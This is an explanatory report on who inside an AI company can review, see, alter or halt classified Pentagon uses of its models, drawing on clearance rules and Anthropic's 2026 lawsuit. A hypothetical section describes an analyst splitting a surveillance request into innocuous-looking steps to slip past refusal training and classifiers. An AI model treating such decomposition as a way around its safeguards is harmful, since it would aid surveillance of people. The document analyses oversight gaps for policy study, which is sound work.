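# Who inside an AI company can limit classified government use of its models

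## How AI models reach classified networks, and what authority over them means

Several American companies supply their large AI models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Some of these models now run on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude, the model his company Anthropic develops. The technology is much the same as in a public chatbot. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer or carries out a series of steps on a computer.

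Developers write usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with their models. Some have also announced red lines, which are uses they say they will not permit. Anthropic has two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon broke with the company in early 2026 over whether a contract should contain them. A written limit does little unless someone at the company can learn that a customer has crossed it and then do something about it. It is far from clear that anyone can do either on a classified network, since most of a developer's own staff are not allowed to see what happens there.

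### From the developer's servers to a secret network

In ordinary commercial use, a developer keeps control of its model. The model runs on machines the developer owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can record and filter prompts, replace the model quickly, and close accounts. In classified work, the developer loses most of this control because of how the Pentagon categorizes its computing systems.

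Cloud services that hold Pentagon data have an Impact Level, a number that rises with the sensitivity of the data. The Defense Information Systems Agency defines Levels 5 and 6 in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the rulebook for companies that want to host such data. Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information. GenAI.mil, the AI platform that the Pentagon launched for its whole workforce in December 2025, works at this level, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. The guide leaves anything higher to other policies, so an outsider can check much less about Level 7, which DefenseScoop describes as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive material.

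The biggest change is from Level 5 to Level 6. A commercial cloud approved for Level 5 may still be reachable from the internet. At Level 6, DISA requires dedicated machines in a facility approved for classified work. The machines must form a "closed self-contained environment" that includes the tools for managing the service. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, or through other approved circuits. A network with no connection to the public internet is called air-gapped. A Level 6 cloud may be on the cloud company's own premises and still be inaccessible to nearly everyone who works there.

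A model consists of a very large file of numbers (the weights) and the software that runs it. To install one on an air-gapped network, the developer hands over both, and an operator copies them onto the machines inside. The prompts, answers and records of use then stay on that network. An improved version has to be transferred the same way, and someone inside has to accept and install it.

Who that operator is matters about as much as the gap does. A developer could have its own cleared employees run its model inside the network, but often another company acts as an intermediary. Claude came into classified work through Palantir, a defense software contractor. Microsoft operates Azure Government Secret, a secret-level cloud with a direct link to SIPRNet. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the cloud's staff as cleared US citizens.

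Amazon Web Services (AWS), another cloud company, describes in *Data protection* what a developer gives up in such a handover. The developer delivers its model, and AWS makes a full copy in an account that only AWS operates. The developer has no access to that account, its logs, or customers' prompts and the model's responses. These terms cover the commercial service. A classified contract could differ, but it would be odd if it let an outside developer see more.

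The Pentagon's own data rules also limit what a cloud company can see and do. Under DISA's rulebook, the Pentagon owns whatever its users put into a cloud, and the cloud company may use that data only as the contract allows. Pentagon systems must also be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls, so even a company that owns the building and the machines may be unable to read the stored files. The cloud company owns some records, such as those it needs for billing or for spotting malicious activity, unless the contract provides otherwise.

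Open models leave the developer with almost no control over their use. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centers on its Nemotron models. Users can inspect the internals of such models and modify them for defense work, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A customer who can modify a model can also weaken the safeguards that came with it.

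All of these arrangements now coexist. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon, using the name War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly develop models, while others mainly supply the computers. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorized to operate on the classified networks.

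### The prototype agreements of July 2025

The classified deployments grew out of earlier contracts. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's award was already public; Dawn dated its announcement to June. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question. According to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, Anthropic planned to build working prototypes on Pentagon data and help anticipate hostile uses of AI.

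Little else was public until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the rest shows four deals that go well beyond a sale of software and share a good deal of their wording.

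All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would provide their best language models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how well current models perform and what later ones might do. Engineers and policy experts from each company would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulations of real situations. Another shared passage describes future rounds of refining the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

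The companies also took on the task of predicting the dangers their own next models or features might bring, so that new capabilities would not surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because a company should not judge its own product's risks, and that the forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them. She would rely on independent assessment instead.

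Her objection is fair, but the clauses have a different weakness on the question of company authority, which is that they provide only for advice. They could show some employees what the Pentagon wants the models for, well before anyone installs them. Nothing that The Intercept reports from the shared clauses lets a company refuse a particular use, though the redacted text may contain other terms.

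The agreements also kept changing after they were signed. Amendments added new deliverables, and the government has withheld their descriptions. The talks with Anthropic broke down over one such amendment. The released OpenAI documents include a clause calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both sides say this clause was never in the final contract. Even if it wasn't, an employee who read and approved the July 2025 agreement had not approved what it became seven months later.

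### Who inside a developer might object

Five groups inside an AI company matter here, and they know different things. Three of them are the safety team, the policy staff and the government-business staff. The safety team tests a model for dangerous behavior and designs its safeguards. It is the most likely to know how the model fails, but it may have no part in negotiating contracts. Policy staff write the usage policy and decide what it means in doubtful cases. Government-business staff find the customer, negotiate the terms and support the installation. They are the most likely to hold security clearances and to know what the customer is doing, but they also have the strongest commercial reason to keep the customer happy.

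The chief executive can decline to sign an agreement. Amodei did this publicly on February 26, 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The board of directors can overrule or replace a chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and will learn of a particular military use only if someone who knows about it is free to tell the board.

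The authority to block a model's public release is separate from the authority to block a military use of it. Before a public release, the safety team can test the model in the company's own offices and argue for a delay, which works because nobody outside has the model yet. A single customer's use comes later, under a negotiated contract, and possibly with a version of the model that the public never gets. Amodei has said that Anthropic supplied custom models to national security customers. By then, lawyers and sales staff may be the ones who decide what the contract permits.

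AWS's *Data retention* lists certain Claude models that customers of its commercial service can use only if they let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS employees review them. Anthropic requires this as a condition of access, though it does not receive the content. A customer can apply for an exemption, which AWS considers account by account in coordination with Anthropic. A rule attached to a model's release can therefore have an exception for one customer, and different people may decide on the rule and the exception.

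### Four powers and one request

Authority over a deployed model consists of four powers: to review a use beforehand, to observe that use, to change how the model behaves, and to stop the service. A company can have one without the others, so a general claim to "control" a model means little.

A hypothetical request helps tell them apart. An analyst in a military intelligence office is working on a secret network with a file of phone locations that the office bought from a commercial broker. Most of the phones belong to Americans. The analyst asks the model to group the phones by the address where each one is located overnight, then list those that were at two political demonstrations.

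The request is awkward because it may be legal. Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI can combine such scattered data into a picture of any person's life. An all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, could cover the request even if the developer considers it surveillance. The developer and the Pentagon might also disagree in good faith about whether one analyst working with one file counts as "mass" surveillance.

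**To review a use beforehand** is to examine it before it starts and refuse it or set conditions. Nobody at the developer could review this particular request, because it does not exist until the analyst types it. Staff could review the category of request, but only if purchased location data had come up, for example at a tabletop exercise or in a contract negotiation. The government-business staff would then know of it, and perhaps the policy staff. The company's negotiators could ask for a prohibition, and the chief executive could refuse to sign without one. The safety team could try similar requests on made-up data before delivery and report what the model did.

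**To see a use** is to find out what users do with the model. The analyst making a request knows, and the analyst's supervisor and whoever at the Pentagon reads the system's logs may know too. Cleared employees of the cloud company might notice something if the contract allows them to look. The developer would ordinarily learn nothing. Anthropic stated in an April 2026 court filing, summarized in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them.

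The most likely exception is a forward-deployed engineer, a company employee who works beside the customer to fit the model to its tasks. OpenAI's amended contract provides for such engineers, even at combatant commands. An engineer who saw the location request would have the information the safety team would want, but the rules on classified information might forbid sharing it.

**Changing how the model behaves** is the only power that a developer can exercise in advance and have carry over to the classified network. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and its effects are stored in the weights, so it works even when nobody is monitoring the model. A suitably trained model might decline to list the demonstrators. There may also be filters around the model, and classifiers that flag forbidden uses. Together with refusal training, these safeguards make up the safety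 stack.

The model might also comply, because the file need not be labeled as purchased or as American, and the analyst could break the job into steps that each look like routine sorting. A classifier could flag the work, but the flag would go to whoever runs the system, which at Level 6 is probably not the developer. If the safety team later learned of the problem and trained a better version, the Pentagon or its cloud operator would still have to install it.

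**Stopping the service** means ending access for one user or for the whole customer. The Pentagon can do this at once, since a supervisor can order the analyst to stop using the model or have the account closed. A cloud company that runs the machines may also be physically able to cut off access, whether or not its contract allows it. DISA's plans for a sudden cloud shutdown, for example through bankruptcy, require Pentagon offices to be able to move their data out on short notice.

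A developer cannot remotely shut off a model running on an air-gapped network, as Anthropic told the court. The developer can withhold new versions, decline to renew the contract or sue, but analysts could keep using the installed copy in the meantime.

Even the customer needs time to remove a model it has built into its work. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on September 10, 2026 that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic's models was complete, roughly half a year after the break (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Threatening to leave therefore gave a sole supplier some leverage for a while. Michael called relying on one model a mistake, and the Pentagon has since signed up several suppliers. If one of them withdrew over the location request today, the analyst could probably put the same request to another company's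 model.

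## Security clearances and who in a company may know

The rules of the National Industrial Security Program, the federal system for companies that handle classified information, govern whether anyone at a developer may learn of the location request. They are set out in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon by approving companies, vetting their employees and inspecting their security. The rules exist to protect secrets, and they give no special status to a supplier that wants to check how a customer uses its product.

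### Approving the company and its executives

A facility clearance is a finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information; storing that information requires a separate approval. A company cannot apply for the clearance itself. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared company must sponsor it, and it must need classified information to compete for a contract or take part in one. Palantir, which brought Claude into classified work, is the kind of company that could sponsor a developer. A developer that only hands its weights to a cleared cloud company may never need classified information. It would then have no grounds for a facility clearance, and without one its employees could not see classified information under its contracts.

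Sponsors can be hard to find because government offices are often unwilling to sponsor a company or don't understand how to, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which draws on evidence from 105 organizations. MITRE also found that reviews of foreign ownership commonly take 40 weeks or more, which could matter to a developer with large investors abroad. DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances, and it returns 67% of applications as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A developer that the Pentagon is eager to sign up probably gets more help than most.

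Three company officials must be cleared to the same level as the company. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility, and the facility security officer supervises its protective measures. The third runs a program to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might use their access to do harm. One person can hold more than one of these posts. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations", and this is the only executive the rules require to know what the company is doing on a secret network.

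In a small developer, the senior management official would be the chief executive. In a larger one it might be someone else, because DCSA assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately. A developer could put its classified business into a subsidiary and name the subsidiary's head as the senior management official. The parent's chief executive, who sets the company's red lines, might then have no clearance unless DCSA required one.

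### Directors without clearances

The rules also cover the board of directors and anyone else who owns a majority of the company or has authority to influence its management or its classified work. DCSA can require these people to get clearances or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board adopts a resolution and sends DCSA a copy.

The resolution's prescribed wording affirms that the director will neither need nor have access to classified information, and that the director's role gives them no power to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" when the company carries out classified contracts.

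The second part is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a board's safety committee, which is to affect the company's policies and practices, if necessary by stopping a deployment. If the committee's members have no clearances, the board has told the government in writing that they are in no position to harm the company's classified work. A company could argue that a safety restriction isn't "adverse" because it makes the work better, but the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept that if the committee wanted to withdraw a model from a secret network.

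The resolution probably limits what directors know more than what they can formally decide. It is an assurance to a security agency and does not change the company's bylaws. Excluded directors can still vote on the published usage policy, on unclassified contract terms, and on whether to do military work at all. But they cannot examine a particular classified use, so they would have to rely on management's account of it.

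A company could avoid much of this by getting security clearances for some committee members. Even then, a director with a Secret clearance would need a higher one to hear about Top Secret work. The rules provide a separate exclusion resolution for that situation.

### Why a clearance is not enough

An employee must have a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know before seeing classified information. Under eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, someone who already holds the information determines need to know by deciding that the recipient requires it for work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program".

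This definition is a serious obstacle for a safety team. A researcher may have excellent reasons to see how analysts use a model, such as checking whether its refusal training works, but those reasons come from the company's policies. Unless the contract makes safety monitoring part of the work, a Pentagon official could fairly say that the researcher doesn't need to see the analysts' requests to fulfill the contract. The contract's wording therefore matters more than the number of cleared people. OpenAI has promised to involve cleared safety researchers under its February 2026 agreement, but a clearance alone would not entitle them to see any particular use.

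A developer also cannot have its whole safety team cleared as a precaution. It must limit its requests to the minimum number of people it needs, and the rules forbid building up a "cache of cleared employees". It can request clearances only for its employees and consultants, which complicates proposals to use cleared outside reviewers.

A company may put employees forward for clearances during contract negotiations if they need classified information to negotiate. A developer could include a safety researcher or a member of the policy staff in that group, who could then learn what the customer wanted before the company signed, when refusing is easiest.

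No AI developer appears to have published how many of its safety staff hold clearances. The rules bar a company from using its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, but they don't obviously bar it from publishing that number. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a promise of cleared safety staff means two people or fifty.

### Citizenship and waiting times

Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. In rare cases, DCSA can instead grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization, if the person has unusual expertise that a classified contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers a single program or project, and ends when that work ends. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

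The leading expert on a model's refusal training might meet the requirement for unusual expertise. The location file would probably still be off limits, because the authorization does not cover intelligence information. It also excludes anything the government has not cleared for release to the person's country, so a Chinese citizen would have almost no chance of using the authorization.

No reliable public figure exists for the share of AI researchers at American developers who are not US citizens. Estimates of foreign talent often classify researchers by the country of their first degree, and some of those counted as foreign have since become citizens. But the field recruits heavily from abroad, so the person best qualified to judge a safety problem may well be ineligible for the clearance needed to see it.

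A citizen who works for a contractor waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret clearance, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. DCSA presented the figures to an advisory committee, and *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) gives the meeting date as September 2, 2026. For Top Secret, the investigation takes 97 days and the decision that follows takes longer, at 126 days.

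ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave lower figures from earlier in the year, 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. Those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so the difference does not prove that the process has slowed. But DCSA's backlog of pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

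The average wait for a Top Secret clearance is longer than the roughly seven months between the July 2025 agreements and their amendments in early 2026. A researcher who applied on the day of signing and waited the average time would have missed the renegotiation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can grant temporary access during an investigation, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing adverse about the applicant.

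Recruiting someone who already has a clearance can be much quicker than waiting for a new one. The Performance Accountability Council says that approving a vetted worker's transfer within the Pentagon takes up to two days. A developer in a hurry therefore has good reason to recruit from the military, the intelligence agencies and established contractors. These recruits may be very capable, but they are more likely to join the staff who handle government business than the safety team.

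### The nondisclosure agreement

Before seeing anything classified, an employee signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government, so the employer cannot waive it. The employee promises not to give classified information to anyone without confirming that the government has authorized that person to receive it. The promise still binds the employee after they leave the company.

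An employee who refuses to sign the form gets no access, and the eCFR text requires the company to report the refusal to DCSA. However, the form states that it does not override existing law on communicating with Congress, reporting to an inspector general, or protecting whistleblowers.

### Whom a cleared researcher could tell

Suppose a safety researcher with a Secret clearance is working beside the analyst and sees the location request. The use breaks the company's terms, although it may be legal. The researcher wants to tell someone who could act on it.

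The researcher can describe the request only to a manager who has a clearance and needs to know about it for the contract. Even then, they could not discuss it on an ordinary phone, because eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* prohibits conversations that unauthorized people could intercept. The researcher also can't decide that the request shouldn't be secret, because eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification* reserves the original decision to classify information for authorized government officials. The researcher could probably tell an uncleared manager only that they have a concern and want to speak to someone cleared for the project.

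If the researcher told the uncleared manager anyway, the company would have to investigate. Once it confirmed the disclosure, the company would have to report it to DCSA, along with the researcher's name and any disciplinary action. It would have to do this even if it agreed with the researcher about the analyst.

The chief executive is the best person inside the company for the researcher to talk to, if the chief executive is also the senior management official. The senior management official has a clearance and a duty to stay informed about classified operations, which is a strong argument that they have a need to know. The conversation would have to take place in an approved room, and discussing certain specially restricted programs would require separate permission from the government. If the senior management official is the head of a subsidiary, the researcher would go to that person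 instead.

A chief executive who learned of the request could complain to the Pentagon, but the security rules would provide little support. They require a contractor to verify that classified information in its custody serves only a "lawful and authorized" government purpose. The location file is in the Pentagon's custody, and the analyst's purpose may well be lawful, so the company would have to base its complaint on its contract.

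Neither the researcher nor the chief executive may brief directors who are excluded from access to classified information. A cleared director could hear the details if they needed them for the classified work. Otherwise, the chief executive could recommend leaving the contract and give only unclassified reasons. The directors would then make a large commercial decision without knowing what had prompted it.

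The Pentagon's inspector general investigates misconduct in the department and has staff with security clearances who can receive classified complaints securely. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of Pentagon contractors from dismissal, demotion and other reprisals for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a company manager responsible for dealing with misconduct.

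The complaint must concern something on the statute's list, which includes gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, abuse of authority or a violation of law related to one, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Breaking a company's usage policy is not on the list. If the contract has an all-lawful-uses clause and the request is lawful, the law may not protect any complaint the researcher could make. A contract that expressly prohibited the use would give the researcher a better argument, perhaps that the analyst's superiors had abused their authority.

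Section 4701 excludes the intelligence agencies and reports by their contractors' employees about those agencies' activities. The armed services' intelligence branches count as part of the intelligence community, so the analyst's office may well fall under this exclusion. Since 2018, a separate law, section 3234 of Title 50, has protected intelligence contractors' employees who make lawful disclosures to recipients such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. This protection is weaker because it leaves enforcement to the executive branch, whereas an employee can eventually take a section 4701 case to a federal court.

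The whistleblower law, section 4701, may also not cover OpenAI's 2025 award. The law refers to contracts and grants, and the award was an other transaction agreement, a type of Pentagon contract that falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. The secrecy rules clearly cover such agreements, because they define a classified contract to include any agreement that requires access to classified information.

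Federal agencies also run hotlines that contractor employees can use without fear of reprisal. Under the rules, these hotlines are for reporting security irregularities, such as a mishandled document, and a breach of a developer's usage policy is not one.

Members of Congress do not go through ordinary vetting. For example, a Justice Department rule reproduced by CustomsMobile exempts them from that department's eligibility checks, though it covers only the department's own information. Section 4701 protects a report to a member, but under the Pentagon's procurement regulations this protection creates no new right to disclose classified information. The researcher would be safest asking cleared staff on a committee that oversees the military or intelligence agencies for a secure meeting before describing anything.

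The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also gives employees of some intelligence contractors a formal way to take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. The term covers serious abuses and violations of law in intelligence activities, so the researcher would again have to show more than a broken usage policy.

None of these laws protects a disclosure of classified information to a journalist. The researcher would violate their nondisclosure agreement and could be prosecuted, even if the information concerned their own company's product. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) sets out the criminal laws and the civil and administrative penalties.

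The researcher could also say nothing and ask to leave the project. If leaving meant giving up access to classified information, the company would have to report the request and the researcher's reason for it to DCSA.

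## Anthropic's usage terms and its lack of access after deployment

More is public about Anthropic's classified work than about any other developer's because of a lawsuit the company filed in March 2026. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon named it a supply chain risk, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Both sides then had to tell judges, partly under oath, what a developer can see and do once the military has its model, and Anthropic said it can see and do nothing.

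Anthropic had no access to the machines that ran its model, but this was not because it lacked security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and some Anthropic employees also have clearances.

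### The route through Palantir and Amazon

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Analysts would use Claude through Palantir's data-analysis platform, which ran on AWS's cloud and had approval for Impact Level 6. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic said that such partnerships helped officials process complex data quickly, spot trends, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. By early 2026, Claude was reportedly the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

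This arrangement spared Anthropic from running anything on a secret network, but it put another company between Anthropic and the users. The companies that ran the platforms were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the terms in a March 2026 memorandum as part of a contract with "our Prime contractor". Anthropic's first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office came in July 2025 and was for prototypes. If an analyst on Palantir's platform broke the usage policy, Anthropic's most obvious complaint would be against Palantir, which might not have known about the breach either.

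### Exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy prohibits, among other things, designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent, which would have ruled out a good deal of intelligence work. In June 2024, Anthropic said it would write exceptions into its contracts with carefully selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, but the bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

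The exceptions grew, and the district court found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon platforms allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon had asked to replace the whole policy with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

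The analyst's request to track demonstrators by their phones would clearly violate the ordinary policy, since nobody in the file consented. Under the terms Anthropic was offering by early 2026, the request would be a violation only if one analyst working with one file counts as mass surveillance. Anthropic reviewed categories of military use beforehand and approved most of them.

It is unclear who inside the company gives that approval. The published policy lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for a government customer if the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", but it doesn't specify whose judgment that is. During the dispute it was largely that of the chief executive, Amodei, who exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, joined Amodei at a February 24 meeting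 with Pentagon head Pete Hegseth.

The safety staff's contribution is easier to see in Anthropic's arguments than in its decisions. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also told the court that it had never tested Claude for either of the two prohibited uses and lacked confidence that Claude would be reliable in lethal autonomous warfare. A safety team supplies this kind of judgment. It gave Amodei a technical reason to refuse, but did not by itself give the safety team a vote.

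Anthropic's board is in an unusually good legal position to refuse a military contract. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh safety and social effects against profit and could refuse a contract on those grounds. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect some of the directors, so the Trust's influence on a military contract would be indirect. The court papers' account of the negotiations centers on Amodei and does not make clear whether the board or the Trust had to approve any exception.

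### Claude Gov and its refusals

Anthropic also trained separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon began using them through partner platforms in March 2025, and Anthropic announced them that June. Anthropic used feedback from the agencies to build them. The agencies wanted better handling of classified material, stronger skills in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data.

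Anthropic complained frankly about refusals. Claude Gov is less likely than the commercial model to refuse requests that involve classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. This is sensible because documents marked secret are normal working material on a secret network, whereas one that turns up in a commercial chatbot may be a sign of a leak.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude rather than such a model, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the agency. The government's lawyers later cited the episode against the company, though the district court saw nothing in the record suggesting that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

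Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, and each is weaker in Claude Gov. The first is training, which still shapes what Claude Gov will do but produces fewer refusals. The second is monitoring, which on the commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's limited monitor records risk scores for prompts but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The third is the usage policy, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on Pentagon systems.

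Software on the government's side already produces risk scores that could help find a forbidden use, and those scores stay there. If the analyst's location request received a high score, someone with access to the system's records might notice, but nobody on Anthropic's safety team would.

### What Anthropic swore it cannot do

Most of the detail about access comes from a sworn declaration in the California case by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company has "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working". Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment.

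Ramasamy also explained why Anthropic can't covertly change a model after it is deployed. A deployed model does not change or deteriorate on its own, and it can't receive updates the way ordinary software does. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model, which then replaces the old one completely. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the results with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

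The company repeated the point to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, where it was challenging a second designation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, says that the company's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify a running model, and that the company cannot operate or access any classifier or other monitoring system there. It says Anthropic can influence how its models behave for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

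Anthropic had an interest in describing itself as powerless, since the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much power. But the Pentagon and its contractors were well placed to contradict it, because they run the systems and know who can log in to them. In California they offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. They would probably have presented any such evidence they had, given how much it would have helped them.

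In the appeals court, Michael listed ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery and mentioned the company's cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work on Pentagon tasks under Pentagon oversight. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement gives the company's staff and safeguards a larger continuing role.

### The claim of an operational veto

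Hegseth said publicly on February 27 that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Michael argued in a four-page memorandum dated March 2 that Anthropic's usage limits went beyond what the law forbids and would therefore give the company an "operational veto". He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions, and he warned that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during a military operation.

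The government did not dispute Heck's sworn account of the February 24 meeting. In that account, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

Michael's claim about an approval role came from a single conversation, which he later identified as a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic denied ever saying it wanted an approval role, and said it had proposed contract language disclaiming any veto. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

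These accounts are more compatible than they seem. An exception by phone would be a concession from Anthropic, whose answer would otherwise always be no, but for an officer in the middle of an operation, waiting for an executive to answer is much like asking for permission. The Pentagon understandably disliked the idea, particularly if the executive would have to judge a secret operation in minutes. But only the contract would have required the call. If nobody had called, Claude would have kept running and Anthropic would not have known.

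In the California case, the government soon stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Michael told the court on March 17 that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risks of new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They also did not claim that the Pentagon's audit of its existing Anthropic technology had found any malicious changes.

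### A question about an operation

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, though the newspaper did not establish what Claude had done. According to other press reports, someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir whether Claude had been involved, and the question alarmed the Pentagon.

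The court record supports only part of this. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The district court calls this the "Operation Incident" and does not name the country or the software company, so the connection to Venezuela and Palantir comes from the press.

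No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it penalized the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. He also wrote that the contract clearly permitted it, so neither side was claiming the operation had crossed a red line.

The dispute is about what the executive meant. Michael took the comment as questioning whether the operation was proper. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law or morality, or only about whether Claude could do the job. Amodei wrote on February 26 that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. That could be true even if Michael described the incident accurately, because asking about a use is different from objecting to it.

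If the use was classified, the need-to-know rule would probably have kept the executive from getting an answer. But Anthropic had few alternatives to asking, since it could not check how its model was used. The Pentagon then cited the question as one reason for calling the company a security risk, which gives other developers a good reason not to ask how their models are used.

### Rules that the company cannot check

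Anthropic can't see prompts or reach the running model, so it is in no position to sabotage an operation. This is its best defense against the sabotage charge. But the lack of access is also the biggest weakness of its usage policy, because the company can't tell whether analysts respect its two red lines.

To reassure the Pentagon, Amodei said he knew of no case in which the usage limits had obstructed a military operation. Perhaps nobody in the military wanted to do anything the limits prohibited. But he could have said the same if analysts had been ignoring the limits, because Anthropic would probably never have heard about it.

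The limits still had some value, because officials who accept a written restriction may pass it on to their staff, and a military lawyer can point to it when an analyst asks what is allowed. The Pentagon fought hard to remove two short prohibitions, which suggests that it expected them to matter, though it may simply have objected to a supplier setting any limits. But Anthropic was relying on the customer and its contractors to enforce the rules.

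### What Anthropic can still do

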